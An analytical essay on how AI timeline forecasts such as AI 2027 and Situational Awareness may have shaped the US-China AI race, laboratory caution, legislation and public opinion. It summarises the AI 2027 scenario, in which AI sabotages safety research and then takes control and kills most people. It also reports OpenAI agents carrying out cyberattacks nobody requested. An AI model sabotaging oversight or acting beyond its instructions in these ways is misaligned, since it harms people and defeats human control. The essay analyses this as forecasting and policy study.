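The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is an example of better evidence. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, American intelligence analysts projected that it would have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by about mid-1959, 100 missiles roughly a year after the first ones, and 500 within two or three years. These figures were largely estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians and journalists took them as predictions of what the factories would produce. Senator John F. Kennedy made the predicted gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

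The missile gap did not exist. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the analysts cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets actually had about four operational missiles, while the United States had dozens. By then Kennedy had asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build land-based Minuteman missiles twice as fast.

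Historians can read the estimates, the speeches that used them and the budget requests that followed, but the forecast explains only part of the build-up. The Air Force and its contractors wanted more missiles anyway. In February 1961, weeks before Kennedy sent his request to Congress, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. The Minuteman force still grew to 1,000. Once the programmes had budgets and supporters, they could continue without the forecast that had helped to justify them.

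The parallel with AI fails in several ways. Secret government estimates started the missile gap, whereas most AI forecasts come from companies and private researchers. American hawks in 1960 said their country was falling behind, but Aschenbrenner and Trump said it was ahead and had to stay there. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles by photographing launch sites. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last longer.

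The most important difference is that an AGI forecast can be self-fulfilling. Money that governments and investors spend because AGI seems near goes into building AGI. The missile build-up paid for American missiles rather than Soviet ones, so it did nothing to make the 1957 forecast come true and instead produced a gap in America's favour.

### Laboratories that fear falling behind

The clearest documentary evidence that a forecast led someone to join the race predates all of these cases. In February 2015, Sam Altman used his blog to recommend *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of advanced AI. In May, Altman sent Elon Musk an email that later became public in their legal dispute. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it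 first". The two men and others founded OpenAI that December. Bostrom's warning may therefore have helped to create one of the main competitors.

The email is good evidence because Altman wrote it privately, before the decision, and gave the forecast as his reason. But he gave no date, and he may have had motives he did not mention, such as ambition.

A shorter timeline gives a laboratory a stronger reason not to delay. Suppose a laboratory is considering six months of extra safety testing, and its rival is equally likely to finish in any month of the next three years. The rival then has a 6 in 36 chance, or about 17%, of finishing during the delay. If the forecast covered thirty years instead and nothing else changed, the chance would be 6 in 360, or under 2%. A laboratory that values being first at $100 billion would therefore put the expected cost of the delay at about $17 billion under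 the three-year forecast and $1.7 billion under the thirty-year one.

A high risk estimate instead gives a company reason to slow down, because testing is worth more if the system is dangerous. The same company can face both pressures at once. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that companies that fell behind would never catch up, and in November 2026 it delayed its next model, with its chief executive warning of what misaligned AI might do. Whether a forecast speeds up a laboratory therefore depends partly on whether its leaders pay more attention to when AI is predicted to arrive or to how dangerous it is predicted to be.

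Simulation games give some idea of how people behave under such pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants play governments and AI companies. Players in charge of laboratories tended to focus on rapid development, and those playing governments on competition with China. When the race narrowed to two American companies, the competition led them to neglect safety. Cooperation was difficult, especially between regulators. These results make the mechanism plausible, but the games are built on the assumption that advanced AI offers enormous rewards. To isolate the effect of forecasts, researchers would have to give some players a prediction of AGI in three years and others a prediction of AGI in thirty, then compare how they behaved.

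### What race rhetoric does

Scholars worried about the language of an AI race long before *Situational Awareness*. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the warning that the narrative is risky even if there is no real race. It argues that people who think they are in a race are less likely to take precautions or to cooperate with other research groups. This is plausible, but the argument does not measure the effect.

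*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies invoke national security to resist regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. Its example is Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither politician needed an AGI forecast to make his claim.

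*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes research that goes further and describes the US-China race for dominance as largely a fiction when it began. According to that research, many of the prominent people who promote the story stand to benefit from it, through investments or looser rules, and the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, disagrees that the superpower race is a fiction and sees two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Both could be right if the story was exaggerated at first and then helped create the rivalry it described, as in Merton's example of the two nations that expected war.

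Rendall and colleagues think this process is unfinished. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They warn of a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it cannot be sure that the other isn't arming. Forecasts that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world make the dilemma worse, because they raise the stakes of misjudging a rival.

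### Would it have happened anyway?

Investment in AI has grown as short timelines have become more common, but that is weak evidence that one caused the other. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 did a great deal to shorten timelines, as the Irish Examiner notes, and it also showed investors a product that millions of people wanted. Better models can lead to both shorter timelines and more investment, even if no investor reads a forecast.

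Given the order of events, neither Aschenbrenner nor Kokotajlo can have started the AI rivalry between the United States and China. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT and twenty months before *Situational Awareness*. Journalists who spoke privately with President Biden's senior officials found that every conversation "came back to China", according to an account quoted in *The three main doctrines*. The order of events is less useful for judging the effect of forecasting in general, because people have been predicting human-level AI for decades and there is no earlier period without forecasts for comparison.

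A better test would be a case where a forecast changes and the technology does not. The postponement of the *AI 2027* dates came close. If that group's dates had been driving the race, we might expect it to have eased, but months later, in June 2026, Ferguson wrote that the only constraints on either race were financial and physical. This is evidence against a large effect from one group's dates, but not against an effect from short timelines in general, because the new dates were still only a few years away and the laboratories had not given up theirs.

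The strongest evidence would be internal documents, such as an investment committee's minutes or a draft budget that changed after someone cited a forecast. Altman's email comes closest, and it concerns the founding of a company. The evidence on later spending is a pitch deck, which shows what the company told investors but not why they invested. No published document of this kind shows *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* changing a government decision.

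China and the United States offer another comparison, since people in both countries can read the same forecasts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that it is hard to call the contest a race because the two countries have such different goals for AI. If so, forecasts of early AGI are not enough to make a government race for it. But China also has fewer advanced chips, partly because of American controls, and its leaders might race if they could. China is still investing in AI more generally, and *The three main doctrines* lists a 1 trillion yuan investment announced by the Bank of China.

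On this evidence, most of the spending and the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments would probably have happened without the famous forecasts of 2024 and 2025. Companies had a product to sell, and Washington was already trying to hold China back. It is much less certain that OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, would exist if its founders had expected AGI to be a century away. Forecasts may have sped up AI more by persuading a few founders early on than by persuading vice-presidents later.

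## Have AI forecasts led to regulation and caution?

California and New York have passed safety laws for advanced AI that don't mention when it will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasts probably mattered more to Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to delay its next model, but they seem to have been mostly the company's own.

### Forecasts in the legislative record

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Its findings included a warning that future AI could help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but gave no date or probability. In his press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority and 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling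 into the hands of dangerous groups. These figures measure researchers' concerns, not the timing or probability of harm.

Forecasters could still have influenced the bill. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organised a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a group can help write a bill because of what it expects from AI, even if no lawmaker cites a forecast. A senator who already wants a bill can also look for a survey to support it.

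Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to singling out models by their size and cost, and he wanted rules grounded in evidence. The expert group he then asked for advice included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In its final report of June 2025, the group argued that evidence for policy should include predictions and simulations as well as harm that has already happened. It said that if those who predicted the most extreme risks were right, which it considered uncertain, doing nothing would have very serious consequences. But to argue that the danger had grown since the veto, it relied on the AI companies' own tests rather than forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

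Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Its findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and it defines a catastrophe by the scale of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, takes a similar approach. A legislator could support either law regardless of when, or whether, they expect AGI to arrive.

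Timelines have featured more openly in arguments over federal law. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. In June 2025, he argued in the New York Times against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation proposed in Congress, writing that AI could change the world fundamentally "within two years". The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In November 2026, Amodei was still proposing a federal law on frontier AI.

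Other arguments were at least as prominent in that vote as the forecast of a short timeline, though the result looks like a success for the forecast. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the move to drop the plan, wanted to protect children and musicians. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, an argument that works only if forecasts are unreliable.

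### From METR's estimate to Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, a series of alarming forecasts and a costly act of caution came within weeks of each other. The series began on 5 November with a measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's staff and internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

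METR's central estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

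Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimated that labour would now have to speed up tenfold. She wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

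On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates for an AI that can replace human AI researchers forward to 2027. On 16 November, Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute who had recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview (Patel, 2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they did not slow down.

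Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, wanted the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being built, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He also said which of his figures assumed no slowdown, so a reader could accept his forecast without supporting a pause.

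His warning also influenced the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, who wrote the next day that the interview had further shortened his own timelines, which were already getting shorter (Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026)).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted time to improve alignment, so that the model behaves more reliably as intended, and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training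 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

METR's estimate may not have led to the forecasts, nor the forecasts to the delay. The training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided to postpone it before Christiano spoke, or even before METR published. In the paragraph about the delay that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei mentions neither METR nor anyone's forecast. Christiano and Amodei both worried about stolen models, but many people had worried about this before them, so Amodei need not have got the concern from Christiano.

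Anthropic also knew about the acceleration long before the public did. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it called a higher figure plausible. In September, Amodei gave this acceleration as his first reason for slowing down. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. METR's estimate and Anthropic's delay may therefore both have come from the same internal figures, in which case the delay could have happened without METR's report.

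The figure of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. According to Cotra, the company stated in its stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she thought it had already done so. A company near such a threshold has a reason to say "less than two" rather than "roughly two", even if it believes both are accurate. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more.

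The episode is fair evidence that a laboratory's own expectations can make it more cautious, but weak evidence that other people's published forecasts did so. Those forecasts may have made the delay easier to explain to Anthropic's shareholders, who had been able to buy its stock for less than two weeks. It is also unclear how much caution the delay involved. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Dated internal records of the decision could settle both points.

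### Did people update too quickly?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings on whether AI speeds up AI research, then changed his mind. On 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people had concluded too much from them. People with long timelines mostly doubt that an excellent AI researcher would lead to an AI that beats experts at everything, because that step may require data from fields where data are slow to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that step.

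He also questioned how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. In one model that Tadepalli used, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would by itself multiply the pace of progress by 1.24. Anthropic had good reason to expand its experimental computing power, since researchers who work faster can use more experiments.

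Some commentators had supported the high estimates with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli showed that even a sevenfold speed-up has a strange implication, which is that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. He assumed, in effect, that a research team's output grows with the square root of its size, so matching a sevenfold speed-up would take 49 times as many people. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the models, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

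That comparison is less damaging than it looks. OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the latest models and GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher. He is more persuasive on Google DeepMind, which caught up in public benchmarks even though he and many others had thought its internal models were too weak for it to compete. Catching up should have been very difficult if AI assistance now decided who led the field. He found people's updates suspiciously asymmetric, and DeepMind's recovery should have lengthened some timelines.

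Mowshowitz complained instead that many people were only now making a change they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace, although he too worried that some were overreacting. In late November, well-informed people still disagreed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even a 20% chance warranted a serious plan.

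### What forecasts do to public opinion

Forecasts might also lead to regulation by alarming voters. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest published test of catastrophe stories. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

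The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. They found no consistent evidence that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group considered those harms more likely than such a catastrophe.

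These results concern beliefs about risk, and a voter can become more worried without wanting a new law. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested more directly whether timelines affect support for policies, in an experiment announced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They showed 2,440 American adults forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that respondents became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income hardly changed. The experiment was about automation, so a forecast of catastrophe might affect policy support differently.

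A forecast can also shift people's views in opposite directions, leaving an average effect near zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effect on employment. The information reduced their concern overall, but it raised or lowered their demand for government policies depending on their prior beliefs. A forecast about AI could similarly make both sides of an argument more sure of their views without changing the total support for a law.

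Many people may not need persuading to support AI policies. Engagious, a company that tests political messages, found that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe (*AI message testing August 2026*). Liberals found messages citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that stories about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to threats to their work, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical experience but also a message to promote.

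Experts seem hard to move as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, each of whom read one of four texts assigned at random. One was an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. None of the texts significantly shifted the experts' beliefs, but with fewer than 30 readers per text, the survey could have detected only a large effect. All these experiments measure the effect of one brief exposure, whereas an official may hear the same forecast for months from people she trusts.

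### The backlash of 2025

When timelines lengthened in 2025, opponents of regulation used the change as evidence for their position. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had predicted one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were performing at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who later felt misled by the postponement of *AI 2027*, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

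Nobody could prove a forecast for 2027 wrong in August 2025. Sacks had a point about the companies staying close together, and DeepMind's recovery a year later supports it. But he dismissed self-improvement too quickly, since METR found that it was speeding up Anthropic's research by late 2026. The new timelines gave the administration a better argument against regulation, but they probably didn't create its opposition, because Vance had warned against excessive regulation months earlier.

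Longer timelines weaken the case for some policies much more than for others. Sarma and colleagues point out that aggressive near-term safety requirements assume short timelines, while government expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Laws that make companies publish safety plans and report incidents are mostly of the second kind. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after Sacks's post, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a month after *AI 2027* postponed its dates. Both laws were weaker than their early supporters had wanted, but short timelines had never been their main justification.

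### Telling a successful warning from a false alarm

When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the forecaster has no disaster to cite as evidence that the warning was right. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% without precautions and 3% with them, while a sceptic puts it at 1% either way. If governments take the precautions and no catastrophe occurs, the forecaster had given that outcome a 97% chance and the sceptic 99%. The outcome does little to show which of them was right, but the public will remember an alarm followed by nothing. If governments had taken no precautions and no catastrophe had occurred, the probabilities would have been 70% and 99%, and the outcome would have been some evidence for the sceptic.

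A warning can explain a missed forecast only if people took precautions in response and those precautions were large enough to matter. Nobody slowed frontier AI substantially in 2025, so *AI 2027* could not be credited with postponing AGI. Likewise, a six-week delay at one company cannot explain why a forecast was a year too early. Forecasters can make this easier to judge by saying in advance what they expect with and without a slowdown, as Christiano partly did.

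Comparing places that heeded a warning with places that ignored it can help show whether the precautions were necessary. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Italy prepared much less than the United States and also had few problems. That suggests some of the American spending was unnecessary, although Italy benefited from software that others had corrected. Observers could similarly compare AI laboratories that adopt a precaution with those that don't, at least for accidents smaller than a global catastrophe.

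Precautions can also produce evidence of the danger they were meant to prevent. If Anthropic published the security holes and alignment failures it found between November and January, outsiders could judge whether the delayed model would have been dangerous without the extra work. An empty list would make the next delay harder to justify, though it would not prove that there had been no danger.

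## How did the authors of AI 2027 handle its fame?

*AI 2027* made the AI Futures Project famous, so the group's later forecasts had a large audience. The group has published its forecast dates, its code, its changes of mind and, since July 2026, the policy it wants. Judging by these publications, its members have said what they believed, but they have sometimes chosen how and when to say it with readers in mind.

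### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. In early 2027 its AI agents are close to doing all of its coding, and China steals its leading model. The agents then build better successors so quickly that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, exists by the end of the year. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and one of them leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

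In the "race" ending, which the authors thought more likely, the AIs gradually take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and barely manages to build an AI it can trust.

AI 2027 says in its foreword that the scenario is not a recommendation and that "our goal is predictive accuracy". It explains that the authors finished the race ending first, then added a more hopeful one that started from roughly the same premises. Co-author Eli Lifland gave further reasons for having two endings in an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The authors feared that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and thought that two would appeal to more kinds of reader. They also tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe,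 but could not make the politics believable. The slowdown ending therefore needs more luck than they expected. Readers who see humanity die in one ending and survive in the other may still take the slowdown as advice.

The authors also denied that they wanted to influence the outcome. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they wrote that some people mix prediction and recommendation "hoping to create a self-fulfilling-prophecy effect". They said they were "emphatically" not doing this, because they hoped that the scenario would not come true. But this denial doesn't cover the opposite motive. Someone who publishes a catastrophe scenario in the hope of avoiding it has an obvious reason to want the forecast to prevent what it predicts. Lifland told AXRP that the group chose a scenario partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.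 Accuracy was therefore not the only goal, though this doesn't mean that anyone skewed the dates.

### Why 2027?

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the group began its first draft in early 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, disclosed the gap at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his site Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the group had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that fast.

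The most likely year is called the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The two can be years apart, as in this invented forecast, in which no year after 2030 gets more than 5%:

| AGI arrives in | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Running total | 20% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 100% |

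The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. A forecaster who believes these numbers can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80% chance the answer is a different year.

AI timelines tend to have this shape because many things could delay AGI and few could bring it forward much. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post from the first weeks after the launch, gives the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A scenario built from the most likely outcome at each step will include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Such a scenario will therefore usually run too fast, even if its authors judged every step correctly.

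Almost a million people visited the website in those first weeks, and most of them had not read Alexander's blog. Some people who shared the writers' worries about AI disliked the title, and one complained on LessWrong that it gave up credibility in 2027 for attention now. Sriram Krishnan at the White House later felt misled. In his defence, Kokotajlo said that he had given his median, which was later than 2027, in the first footnote and explained it to a New York Times journalist, and that moving the story back a year would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications. He has since said that of the three titles he liked best at the time, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27".

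On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, the group added a paragraph to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that nobody knew exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been the modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer", which in Lifland's case meant four years longer.

Despite the clarification, several newspapers misread the AI Futures Project's forecasts when it released a new model. They compared the old mode with the new median, which exaggerated the change, and attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo because the website displayed Lifland's by default. The group called the comparison wrong "but tricky", since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group said it had written to each publication and that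 the only one to reply denied any error.

The authors did not hide their medians, so it is wrong to accuse them of dishonesty. They seem to have kept the year in the story mostly because changing it was a nuisance. The year in the title is harder to excuse, because people remember titles and the authors thought the date was probably too early. Lifland told AXRP that the name drew more attention to the date than the group had expected. On balance he was pleased, because many readers had learned that AGI "could happen quickly".

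### What was wrong with the timeline model?

The group published five research supplements with the scenario, and the story came from only some of them, though many readers assumed it came from them all. The forecasts of computing power went straight into the story, and the supplement on AI goals supplied the AIs' motives. But the story's dates didn't come from the timeline model, which the group finished late, when changing the dates would have been a lot of work. Lifland told AXRP that the models of timelines and of the final climb to superintelligence were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". Kokotajlo has said that the group would still have rewritten the story if the timeline model had made 2027 implausible.

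In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timeline model and its code. The model predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a human. One of its two methods extrapolated from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. It started with tasks of 15 minutes and assumed their length would at first double every 4.5 months. In one version, which the modellers considered roughly 40% likely, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

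titotal showed that this version has a strange property. The doubling times form a series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 and so on, which never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. After 45 months the curve therefore predicts that AI can complete tasks of unlimited length, whatever length it started from. Peter Johnson, another critic, replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the full model still gave a median of 2035.

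The assumption that each doubling is faster than the last also matters for realistic inputs. Lifland set his threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a human ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. Reaching that from 15-minute tasks takes roughly 16 doublings. They take about 73 months if each lasts 4.5 months, but about 37 if each is 10% shorter than the last. This one parameter halves the wait before the model accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Yet the original model treated the 10% as exact, and titotal found almost no data to support it.

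Other criticisms concerned presentation. A graph the group had shared on social media did not show a typical run of its model. The write-up did not make clear that progress also sped up in the version called "exponential", which assumed that AI would accelerate research. Shorter delays between training a model and releasing it, which the group had used as one argument for accelerating progress, were actually an argument against it.

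Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, withdrew the argument about release delays and promised to correct the graph and the descriptions. They rejected the larger claim that the model was too weak to publish, replying that no AGI timeline can be based on data alone and that an explicit model lets other people find its mistakes. They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much. Lifland then added a note that it might, and in July his AGI median moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

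titotal was right that the graphs made guesswork look like measurement, and the authors were right that every rival forecast contains guesswork too. A forecast can also have a bad model and a reasonable date. By August 2026 the group estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, much closer to the scenario than the flaws in the curve would suggest.

Lifland's reason for not adding a warning is more troubling than the curve. He agreed that readers could mistake the model for a simple extrapolation of data, but he hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared that people outside his circle would then dismiss the model as useless. He conceded that this might be motivated reasoning. A forecaster who decides how much uncertainty to show based on how he expects readers to react is trying to influence them, even if he believes every number.

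### Did the dates follow the evidence?

The group lengthened its timelines through 2025 and shortened them in three steps in 2026. The table draws on the AI Futures Project's clarification, the November post by Lifland and colleagues, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). AGI here means TED-AI, which at least matches top human experts. An "automated coder" exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is defined the same way, but for research staff. All dates are medians except those in the last row.

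| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | First timeline model |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Model corrections (Lifland); talk with another forecaster (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model |
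| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's task lengths; better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two further forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestone changes from row to row in the table, so the dates can't be read as a single forecast moving over time. The assumptions also changed in August 2026. Before then, only some of the forecasters had allowed for governments slowing AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that all the forecasts from then on were conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible.

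The AI 2027 authors lengthened their timelines in 2025, when they had a huge audience and later dates helped officials who opposed regulation. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had been shading their dates to frighten people. Kokotajlo's short timelines also predate his fame. His median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, more than two years before the scenario appeared.

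The group has also been willing to publish an unfavorable assessment of its own forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, but they thought that method was worse. They later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

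Each revision still relies partly on personal judgement, which could be biased towards one answer. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, as he then estimated, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

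In August, Kokotajlo made a judgement that pushed back his forecast for an automated coder. The group's new method took the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and the speed-up needed for an automated coder at 20 times, so the remainder had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have put the automated coder in late 2027. He used 5 months instead, partly out of deference to colleagues who expected slower growth, and got May 2028.

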